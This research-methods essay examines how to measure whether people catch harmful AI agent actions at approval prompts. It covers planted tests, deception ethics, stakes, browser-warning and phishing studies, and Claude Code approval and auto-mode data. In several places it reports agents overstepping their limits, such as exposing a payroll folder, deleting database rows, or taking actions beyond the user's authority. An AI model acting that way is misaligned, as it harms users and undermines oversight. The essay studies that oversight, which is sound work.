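Participants who notice one planted action know they are being tested, and may refuse the next one because they are looking for it. The first planted action therefore gives the least biased estimate of how people behave when they don't expect a test.

Suppose each participant sees five planted actions, and people who have not yet caught one have a 14% chance of refusing it. After their first catch, their chance rises to 60%. The catch rate for the whole group would then rise as follows:

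| Planted action | Participants who have already caught one | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 14% |
| Second | 14% | 20% |
| Third | 26% | 26% |
| Fourth | 36% | 31% |
| Fifth | 45% | 35% |

The average is 25%, nearly double the rate for the first action, so it greatly overstates how often people catch harmful actions unprompted. The rate rises because participants learn that the study contains harmful actions, so the rise isn't evidence that people gradually learn to use the agent safely.

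Noticing one planted action can alert participants to later ones. Researchers can treat the first planted action as the main result and use the later ones to study how people behave once they are alert, but this requires a much larger sample. Analysing only the participants who seemed to miss every earlier action doesn't solve the problem, because these people may be less careful than average, and some will have noticed an earlier action but approved it anyway.

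### Asking people what they suspected

After the session, researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking participants what they thought the study was about. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance". Participants know that guessing the purpose may spoil their data, and researchers don't want to lose participants, so participants don't readily admit what they guessed and researchers don't press them. A question such as "You didn't realise that we had planted that, did you?" encourages people to say no.

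Orne recommended starting with an open question, encouraging people to guess if they say they don't know, and leaving specific questions until much later. The interviewer should preferably not know how the participant behaved. A multiple-choice question is a weaker check. When Woodley and colleagues offered a list of possible purposes, 12% of people who had received no cue chose the correct one, about what random guessing would produce.

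Participants may also work out the study's purpose from what happened during it, as Orne pointed out. Someone who has just refused to share the payroll will naturally say that the study was about safety, even if they suspected nothing beforehand. Excluding everyone who gives that answer can badly distort the catch rate. Suppose 28 of 200 participants refuse the planted action, a catch rate of 14%. Afterwards, 24 of those 28 say the study was about safety, as do 10 of the 172 who approved the action. Excluding all 34 leaves four refusals among 166 people, or 2.4%. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and ask them when they first became suspicious, although their memories may be unreliable.

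Orne's alternative was to question people who had not taken part. Researchers could show a separate group the advertisement, the consent form and the first 50 harmless prompts, then ask what they think the study is measuring. If many of them answer "whether people read the prompts", the cover story needs revising. This group never sees the planted action, so their guesses can't come from having noticed it.

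### Whether the deception is justified

The main objection to deception is that people can't properly consent to something they don't know about. Someone who learns that they approved a payroll leak may feel foolish or tricked, even though nothing leaked. Deception can also undermine later research. Orne found that students knew so much about psychologists' cover stories that they often distrusted honest researchers too. One said, "Psychologists always lie!" If people who test software come to expect planted actions, all researchers will find blinding harder.

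Telling participants what a study is about can also help the research. *Falling for Phishing* (2021) did this with its student participants. The researchers acknowledged that it may have made the students examine emails more closely, but it also led them to talk freely about earlier phishing attempts and how those experiences affected their decisions. A researcher who wants to know why people find a prompt confusing has little reason to hide the topic.

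One argument for hiding a study's purpose from participants is that some questions can't be studied openly. If people check more carefully once they know what a study is about, researchers can't use fully informed participants to measure how often people would catch a harmful action unprompted. An inflated catch rate could persuade a company to rely on approval prompts that don't protect its users. The risk to participants is small by comparison if the planted action has no real effect and the researchers explain it promptly.

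That argument justifies hiding a study's purpose when the study measures whether participants notice problems without being prompted, but not when they are predicting outcomes, comparing interfaces or describing their preferences. It also doesn't justify lying to participants when telling them only what the task is would be enough.

Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know the study's purpose. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* let participants withdraw at any time. Withdrawals can slightly bias the result, because people who approved the harmful action may be more embarrassed and so more likely to withdraw. If 28 of 200 people refused the action and 20 of those who approved it then withdrew, the catch rate would rise from 14% to 15.6%. Researchers can report how many people withdrew and calculate the highest and lowest catch rates possible if those people had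 stayed.

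## What changes when nothing real can go wrong?

Many experiments on approval prompts take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where actions can't affect anything outside it. A participant can read the prompt for the Finance folder, realise that strangers will be able to open the payroll, and click "Allow" anyway because the employees are fictional. The click counts as a missed threat even if the participant fully understood the action. This is a problem of ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in ordinary use.

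### Why the bias could go either way

In a sandbox, participants lose nothing of their own when they approve a harmful action. They also have good reason to trust the researchers to prevent real damage. Refusing an action may also delay their payment if it holds up the task.

People lose less by refusing a command when the work isn't their own. A developer with a release due tonight loses time by refusing a command the agent needs, but a paid tester can refuse the same command and never have to deal with the project again.

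The formula for the best criterion, from the section on rare harmful actions, helps explain why the direction of the change is hard to guess. The best catch rate depends on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal, so it stays the same if real work makes both ten times as bad. But people might read more carefully when more depends on the decision, which would raise d′. Researchers therefore need to measure what happens when the stakes change.

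### Bank customers using their own accounts

The classic test comes from online banking. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) recruited 67 customers of one bank, most of them university students, and paid them $25 each. Nineteen played a doctor with a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor and were also told that the doctor wanted to keep the password out of the wrong hands. The remaining 28 used their own accounts.

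Each participant sat alone in a classroom and looked up simple facts on the bank's website, such as whether the number of pennies in the balance was odd or even. During the last three tasks, the researchers introduced increasingly obvious signs of an attack. They first hid the browser's signs of a secure connection. Next, they replaced the security image with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. Customers choose this image in advance, and the bank shows it to them to prove its website is genuine. Finally, the researchers showed a full-page warning that advised people not to continue. The connection to the bank was secure throughout, because the researchers' ethical rules let them make participants feel less safe than they were, but never safer.

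The table shows how many people entered their password at each stage:

| Sign of an attack | Role-play | Role-play with security instructions | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signs of a secure connection | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Security image missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The groups shrink because Schechter and colleagues dropped people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm. On a score covering all three stages, people using their own accounts behaved significantly more securely than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037). Comparing them with only the role-players who had no security instructions is cleaner, because only the account differed, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.184). At the full-page warning, the gap between those two groups was 19 percentage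 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −11 to 50. Role-play probably made people less careful, but the study doesn't show by how much.

Nearly all the people using a real account still entered their password when the security image was missing, and differences between the groups became large only at the full-page warning. Perhaps having something to lose helps only when people notice the danger. If so, a user with a real payroll to protect might refuse a prompt with the words "strangers will be able to read these salaries" but still overlook "anyone with the link". However, the signs of danger always appeared in the same order, so suspicion may also have built up by the last one.

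Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argues that the experiment exaggerated carelessness even among people using their own accounts. The flyers invited people to help make online banking better, and participants could hardly do that without logging in. They worked in a university building, had to finish each task before receiving the next, and couldn't ask for help with the tasks. Patrick suggests making the login one part of a larger task, such as preparing an investment plan, so that people can decline to log in without failing the whole task.

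Patrick also suspects that the most cautious customers didn't take part. Three refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, and five said they couldn't remember their login details, which may have been an excuse. A reader who had reviewed the paper replied that forgetting a password is common. Even if all eight had joined the own-account group and refused to log in without the image, 23 of 33 people, or 70%, would still have entered their password.

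Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that the university setting may have made participants feel safe, but they also give reasons why participants may have been more careful than they would be at home. Participants knew that someone was observing them. They also had less reason to log in, since their task was to check whether a number was odd, while a customer at home may have a bill due.

*On the challenges in usable security lab studies* (Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 2011) repeated an earlier experiment on browser warnings. Participants behaved markedly differently in the laboratory from how they said they would in everyday life, and they attributed the difference to feeling safe in the laboratory. This is good evidence that people think about the setting, but weaker evidence that they would be more careful at home, because someone who has just ignored a warning has an obvious motive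 to blame the setting.

### Putting participants' pay at risk

Researchers can create a small real loss by linking participants' decisions to their pay. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, had 482 people use an invented bank's website from home over several days. Each person's pay for the study was the total deposited in their account. At the last login, an "under maintenance" picture replaced the security image, and 73% of people entered their password anyway.

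Most participants belonged to groups that tested different designs of the image, but two groups tested different incentives. In the control group, 30 of 40 people (75%) entered their password without the image. In the group that received double pay, 35 of 45 (78%) did. The other incentive group read that they would receive no payment if someone compromised their account, and 30 of 44 (68%) entered their password. Neither incentive group differed significantly from the control group.

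Lee and Bauer suggest, based on the result for double pay, that people might behave the same way with larger sums in a real account. The evidence for this is thin. Doubling the pay doubled both what participants could lose and their reward for finishing the study, and the two effects may have cancelled out. The threat of losing payment is a better test, but the approximate 95% interval for its effect runs from a 26-point reduction in password entry to a 12-point increase. The threat also came with advice to choose a strong password, which doesn't protect against a fake website. One participant wrote that they would never have continued with their actual bank account, though only a handful gave reasons like this.

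Rewarding people for catching attacks gives them something to gain, but it also tells them what to look for. Lee and Bauer describe an experiment by Herzberg and Margulies, who offered computer science students bonus points in a course for detecting fake login pages. The students detected about 60% of the attacks in the condition that relied on a clickable security image. But they knew that attacks might happen, and the researchers excluded the 26% who did not try to detect them.

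### Paying people to run an unknown program

The opposite arrangement is to pay people only if they accept a risk. In *It's All About The Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) offered people money to download an unknown program and run it on their own computers for an hour. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and raised the payment each week:

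| Payment | People who viewed the task | People who ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

The program only ran a timer and reported some information about the computer, but participants had no way to know that. Half of the downloads, chosen at random, requested administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows prompt the user for approval. The prompt had no significant effect on whether people ran the program.

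Of the 513 people who ran the program and completed a survey afterwards, about 70% understood that running unknown programs from the site was dangerous. They may still have judged this one to be safe. The consent form said the task was part of a research study, and users of online forums vouched for it because it paid on time and didn't trigger antivirus warnings. Neither fact proved the program was harmless. A participant who approves an agent's command because the study seems trustworthy may be reasoning in the same way.

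The results show that many people will take a risk with their own computer for very little money, at least when a task looks like research. However, the increase from 22% to 43% doesn't show how much extra money it takes to change one person's mind. Christin and colleagues changed the payment from week to week instead of assigning it at random, and the higher payments attracted different people. Participants who received 50 cents or a dollar were more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows, and they rated the danger higher, at 2.92 out of 5 compared with 2.43 for the lower payments.

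### Choosing what to put at stake

In *A Systematic Literature Review of Empirical Methods and Risk Representation*, Distler, Fassl and colleagues (2021) examined 284 security research papers from 2014 to 2018. Most relied on risks participants already faced or on simulated risks, and experiments mainly used simulated ones. To make risks feel real, researchers often used assigned tasks, prototypes and invented scenarios, but they rarely offered incentives for secure behaviour. Distler and colleagues note that fictitious personal data protect participants but make a study less realistic.

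For the folder example, a researcher could choose among these options:

| What is at stake | What it makes real | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary employer's payroll | The task and the prompt | Any loss to the participant |
| A bonus | A small amount of money | Embarrassment, harm to colleagues and lasting damage |
| The participant's own device | Personal files and the trouble of repairing a computer | Fear of harm, if the participant trusts the researcher |
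| The participant's own account | Private data, money and reputation | People too cautious to take part |

An imaginary payroll is cheap and safe, and it suits studies in which people predict what an action will do. It is less suitable for estimating how often people would refuse the action at work. Schechter and colleagues still consider role-play useful for comparing security measures when every group plays the same role. But a prompt that stresses personal loss may work better when people have something real to lose, so even a comparison between two prompts could give a different result outside the sandbox.

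If participants lose bonus money only when they approve harmful actions, they can protect the bonus by refusing everything. To prevent this, the researcher should either deduct money for needless refusals too, or pay the bonus only if the participant completes the task without exposing any other files. The second option reveals less about the study's purpose.

Bonuses may also be too small to justify the effort of reading. Reading 100 prompts might take about 13 minutes, which is worth roughly $3.30 to someone who values their time at $15 an hour. If they think approving everything carries a 10% chance of losing a $5 bonus, their expected loss is only 50 cents. Skipping the reading then makes sense, but the same person might read every prompt at work, where a mistake could get them fired.

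Putting a participant's own device or account at stake is more realistic but harder to justify. Researchers could adapt Anthropic's method, which changed only the words on the prompt, so that a participant appears to share their real Finance folder while the software runs a harmless action. Someone who believes they have just exposed their colleagues' salaries could start calling those colleagues, so the researchers would need to explain the deception immediately. From then on, the participant would know the study's purpose. Distler and colleagues also warn that, over time, people may get used to fake attacks in their everyday activities and ignore real ones.

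### What can 13.6% say about developers in their own code?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but they had no code of their own at risk. The best reason to expect developers to refuse more in their own code is that approving a dangerous command in a test may be sound judgement. A command that deletes every file would be disastrous on a developer's laptop but hardly matters in a temporary test environment. Testers may also have assumed that the company running the study was responsible for its safety. The 13.6% may therefore partly reflect the low stakes.

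The best counterargument is that developers have more reason than testers to let the agent continue. The testers knew someone was evaluating them and had no deadline of their own. Developers may also have approved similar commands in the same project many times before. The banking and Mechanical Turk studies give this argument some support, because many people took risks with their own accounts and computers even after seeing a warning.

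*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests that a lack of real consequences can't fully explain such a low catch rate. Its participants received $10 for a simulation that took about 11 minutes and involved no real accounts. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 65% refused a $12 travel insurance policy and 68% refused a $25 airport lounge pass, although the money was imaginary. But they saw only 18 prompts and could finish the task without the optional purchases. Anthropic's testers may have faced dozens of prompts, and some may have thought the agent needed the dangerous command.

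The banking study allows a rough estimate of how much real stakes might matter. At the full-page warning, 14 people using their own accounts refused to log in and 8 logged in, compared with 8 and 10 in ordinary role-play, so the odds of refusing were about 2.2 times as high with a real account. If working in their own code raised developers' odds of refusing by the same factor, the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to about 26%. The banking groups were so small that the 95% interval for the 26% estimate runs from 9% to 55%, and that interval doesn't account for the differences between a browser warning and a command prompt.

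Developers would match the 89% that Anthropic's classifier caught only if their odds of refusing were about 51 times the testers' odds. An effect that large seems unlikely, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that the classifier would catch more of these particular commands than developers would. It is much weaker evidence that developers miss 86% of dangerous commands in their own code.

### Changing the stakes for the same action

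Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the permission policy study varied what participants had to lose. Comparing developers in their own projects with developers in an unfamiliar test project would be a start, but the groups would differ in how well they know the project as well as in the stakes. Developers know which files matter in their own project, so they may understand a command better there even if they don't care more about the result.

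A fairer comparison would give both groups their own code. Researchers could randomly assign half the developers to work in their actual project and half to work in a copy they know will be deleted afterwards. Developers should agree to either arrangement before learning which one they will get, so that cautious people don't drop out of only one group. Both groups would see the same planted command and its harmless twin, and the software would prevent any real damage.

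After each developer decided, the researchers would ask what the command would have done. If both groups understood it equally well but the group with the copy approved it more often, the lack of consequences would be affecting decisions more than comprehension. If the group with the actual project also gave better answers, having something to lose probably made people read more carefully. With one planted command per person, the study would need about 170 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 26%.

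Researchers could also vary what participants could lose by refusing an action, for example by offering half of each group a bonus for finishing on time. Comparing the two halves would show whether time pressure lowers the catch rate, and whether it still does when a developer's own files are at stake.

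## What do records of real use add?

People who use agents for their own work answer approval prompts every day, with real consequences, and the software can record each answer. For the Finance folder, a log might record that the user clicked "Allow" after two seconds and switched off the link ten minutes later. But it may not include the folder's contents or the original request, which determine whether the link was harmful. It also can't show who the user thought could open the payroll.

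Even the recorded events are ambiguous. The user may have switched off the link because they discovered the payroll, or because the colleague had already downloaded the budget. Similarly, a refusal can mean that the user rejects one action or the agent's whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between the two. They also recommend that these systems avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

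### What happens after people click "Allow"

Logs are useful for studying corrections, which laboratory sessions often end too soon to capture. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their coding-agent logs. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in about 46%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. People who approve prompts freely may therefore still check the results. Checking afterward is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which are easy to undo, but it comes too late if an agent has exposed payroll data and someone has downloaded it.

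About 59% of the code that agents wrote remained in the versions that users saved to their projects. The share was 65% when the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code and 56% when the user also wrote some of it. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could mean that the agent's code was better or that users checked it less. A high approval rate could likewise mean that the agent proposed better actions or that users checked them less.

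Researchers can look for harm in users' complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118, of which only 11 involved damage that was hard to reverse. This method misses any harm that nobody noticed, such as a leaked secret.

Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because the harm is usually clear but the number of uneventful sessions is unknown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports, but this doesn't show how often users stopped similar actions. Anthropic's set of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authority has a related gap. It includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that everyone missed.

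Some collections don't rely on volunteers. *AgentLogs* (2026), for example, covers 635,886 agent sessions, including failed ones, in popular public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It is a better sample of public projects than a collection of volunteers' logs, but researchers would still have to work out which actions were harmful.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

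Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic argues that the high approval rate for prompts suggests many users click through them by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Researchers can learn almost nothing from the approval rate about how many harmful actions users catch. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. One user refuses 90% of harmful actions and 2.9% of harmless ones. Another catches no harmful actions but refuses 3% of harmless ones because they would prefer a different command. Both users approve about 97% of all prompts. Catching every harmful action instead of none would change the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

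The comparison with plans is somewhat more informative, since it shows that users don't accept everything Claude Code proposes. But a plan covers a whole task, and a developer may reject it because it is incomplete or takes the wrong approach. The same developer has much less reason to reject a command that runs the project's tests. Users could therefore reject far more plans than commands even if they read both equally carefully.

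*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a separate survey of developers, provides some evidence that people examine actions less closely than other parts of an agent's work. It concludes that developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily look as closely at the actions it proposes. Respondents who gave agents more autonomy in planning, architecture and security work also reported approving actions without close review more often. These are self-reports, so they have the same weaknesses as other answers about habits.

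Users also influence the approval rate by choosing which prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out many of the actions that users had decided not to review.

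Such rules can change the approval rate without changing what the agent is allowed to do. If a user approves the same test command 97 times and refuses three other commands, the approval rate is 97%. If the user instead clicks "Always allow" the first time, the log contains one approval and three refusals, and the rate is 25%. This makes it hard to compare approval rates between products or between versions of the same product. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer unwanted actions, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

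Approval rates broken down by type of action would be more useful. If users approved 97% of commands that run tests but only 60% of commands that delete files outside the project, they would be distinguishing between the two. Anthropic has not published this breakdown.

### Comparing manual approval with auto mode

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in records from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. A model graded sessions that the company's safety system had flagged for review, using two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured how severe the harm was, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

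Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is better evidence about real harm than the approval rate, but for several reasons it may not show that auto mode prevents harm.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so manual approval would look slightly safer. The ranking reverses whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each kind of session,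 or how many sessions it graded. It could fix this by also grading a random sample of all sessions, although most sessions in that sample would contain no serious harm.

The most serious problem is that users chose their own mode. Those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves will use manual approval for the work in which a mistake is most likely to reach severity 7. The choice of mode also varies with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. The experiment with paid testers avoids this problem because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

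Other differences could favour either mode. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, so it has more chances to do harm in each session. The gap per action could therefore be larger than the gap per session. Manual mode also applies users' broadest rules for allowing commands, which auto mode doesn't. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that these rules allowed without anyone seeing them. That would be a good reason to change the rules, but it wouldn't show that people misread prompts.

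All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. Companies with confidential code may be less likely to agree, and their developers may be more careful.

Grading with a model adds further uncertainty. When Tang and colleagues had a different model grade the severity of damage, it matched the experts' agreed answer 64% of the time, while two experts working separately agreed 71% of the time. Their first automated search for problems also produced many false alarms, partly because the model flagged actions that hadn't bothered the developer. A second check removed 46% of the episodes. Such errors would matter most to Anthropic's comparison if they were more common in one mode than the other. For example, a grader might treat an approved prompt as a sign that the user had asked for the action.

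A company can avoid self-selection by randomly choosing which users get a new default first. Browser makers already run experiments on live users. Almuhimedi, Consolvo and colleagues tested six experimental warnings in Google Chrome and recorded 130,754 appearances. A similar test of auto mode would have to be much larger because serious harm is rare. It would need about 860,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 0.06% to 0.05% of sessions, and more if sessions by the same user tend to be alike.

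### Twenty-five million browser warnings

The best precedent for measuring approval prompts in ordinary use comes from web browsers. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted how often users of Chrome and Firefox ignored a security warning and continued to the website. They recorded 25,405,944 warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, from people who had agreed to share usage data. The warnings covered sites with malicious software, phishing sites, and sites whose identity the browser couldn't verify. The table shows how often users continued:

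| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified site | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users were more careful than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. In two of those studies, 55% to 80% of participants continued past a slightly older Firefox warning about unverified sites. Akhawe and Felt attribute part of the difference to the laboratory, where many people felt safe or wanted to finish the task. The warning's wording had also changed, so the difference does not isolate the laboratory's effect. Still, it gives reason to suspect that experiments in test environments make people look more careless than they are.

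The figures for malicious software and phishing are easy to interpret because nearly all of those warnings were correct. Continuing was almost always a mistake, although some users may have trusted their antivirus software to protect them. Warnings about unverified sites often appear because a harmless site is badly configured, and the browser can't distinguish it from a dangerous one. The 70.2% could mean that users ignored real dangers or that they correctly dismissed false alarms. Most approval prompts are like the warnings about unverified sites, since the log doesn't show which actions were harmful.

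The two browsers also handled repeat visits differently. After a user accepted an unverified site, Firefox remembered the choice by default, but Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one such site and visits another nine times. That user ignores one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). An "always allow" option similarly lowers an agent's measured approval rate, because it removes later prompts that the user would have approved.

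A change in the threats can also be mistaken for a change in the users. The share of Chrome users who ignored the warning about malicious software varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, although the warning stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt think this depended on which sites were on Google's list of dangerous sites. For example, if a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a listed site, Chrome warned its visitors, who might not have believed the warning.

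Decision times gave some evidence about attention. Of the Chrome users who ignored a warning about an unverified site, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. Users were also quickest to dismiss the most common type of error. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of fatigue, but people can also recognise a familiar false alarm quickly.

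Logs may record safer choices even when people's understanding hasn't improved. *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* (Lemos, 2015) describes later research in which Google and University of Pennsylvania researchers found that few people read or understood browser warnings, but that visually emphasising the safe choice could lead people to take it. An approval prompt with a large "Deny" button might similarly increase refusals without helping anyone understand the action.

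### Simulated phishing at a hospital

When researchers can't tell which events are harmful, they can plant some themselves. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee received one a month for eight months during ordinary work. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Whenever employees clicked a link in a simulated email, those in the training groups saw a lesson and those in the control group saw an error page.

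Across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group on average. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. A hospital that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything. Similarly, an agent's maker that compares catch rates before and after redesigning a prompt could mistake the effect of planting different actions for the effect of the redesign, unless it plants the same actions both times or includes a control group.

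Repeated tests also showed, as a single test couldn't, that the failures weren't confined to one small group of careless people. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, even though no single email fooled more than 31% of its recipients. If the same is true of approval prompts, retraining the users who fail one test would leave most of the problem unsolved.

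Training may have done so little because few employees paid attention to it. More than half of the lessons ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. By contrast, volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on training. Studies of approval prompts that explain an action's consequences could likewise overestimate how much the prompts help at work. Participants who saw the consequence display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically took 33 seconds to decide, but users at work may not read the prompt at all.

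An employee who doesn't click on a phishing email may never have opened it, so not clicking is weak evidence that they recognised it. An approval prompt is better suited to this kind of test, since the agent usually waits for an answer. However, the hospital's results don't include an equivalent of a false refusal rate.

The table compares laboratory experiments with the two ways of studying people in ordinary use:

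| | Laboratory experiment | Logs of ordinary use | Planted tests in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Researchers choose the task, the prompt and the stakes | Little, unless the company randomly assigns a feature | Researchers choose the planted action and when it appears |
| Realism | Often unfamiliar work with nothing to lose | Users' own work | Users' own work, at least until they suspect a test |
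| Known truth | Researchers can establish it for every action | Usually missing | Known for planted actions only |
| Rarity | Harmful actions are usually far too common | Natural, but with few known harmful actions to study | Close to natural if each person gets very few tests |
| Consent | Specific, but it may reveal the topic | Often general or absent | Often absent, though researchers could ask well in advance |

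### Could users agree to be tested by their own agent?

Planted tests in ordinary use do well on everything in the table except consent. The hospital's employees knew that it ran phishing exercises but not when, and they had not individually agreed to take part. The hospital explained the test only to trained employees who clicked. Its security, legal and compliance teams approved the work, and it assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs. The university's ethics board decided that the later analysis did not involve human subjects, because the data already existed and were anonymous.

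The maker of an agent could do better by asking individual users for permission to show them one test prompt at some point in the next six months. It would explain that neither button would run the action displayed. The date would be random so that users couldn't predict the test. On that date, the software would hold back the agent's next harmless action, show the test prompt instead, and record the answer. It would then tell the user that the prompt was a test and show the genuine one.

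The software should reveal the test within seconds, whichever button the user clicks, because even a user who refuses may shut down a system to stop an attack that isn't happening. It should never run a test while the agent is connected to a live system or the user is dealing with an emergency. The planted text should stay out of the agent's records so the agent doesn't act on it later.

Users may get used to fake threats and ignore real ones. The company can reduce this risk by telling users that refusing is always the right answer to a test prompt, so that a user who suspects a test has no reason to click "Allow". To measure false refusals, researchers could have judges label a sample of the same users' ordinary prompts instead of planting harmless test prompts.

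The fairness of a test depends mainly on who sees the results. Employees can't freely agree to a test if their manager will see whether they passed, so employers should receive only totals for large groups. Permission for testing should also be separate from the agent's general terms of use.

Asking for permission will make some users more careful, but the random dates let the company check for this. If users catch 30% of planted actions in the first month and about 15% from the third month on, the later figure is the better estimate of their usual behaviour. Volunteers may still differ from people who decline. The company should test many harmful actions, since the hospital's results would have looked very different with only the password email or only the vacation email.

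With these protections, the test seems justified, because it would measure something that companies already rely on and that neither logs nor laboratories measure well. It could also provide some evidence of what users believed. Akhawe and Felt suggested a browser extension that shows volunteers a short survey after they respond to a real warning, with questions on other topics to hide the study's purpose. An agent could similarly ask "What will this action change?" just after a click, for the planted action and an occasional ordinary one. Each person should get the question very rarely, so that they don't start preparing for it.
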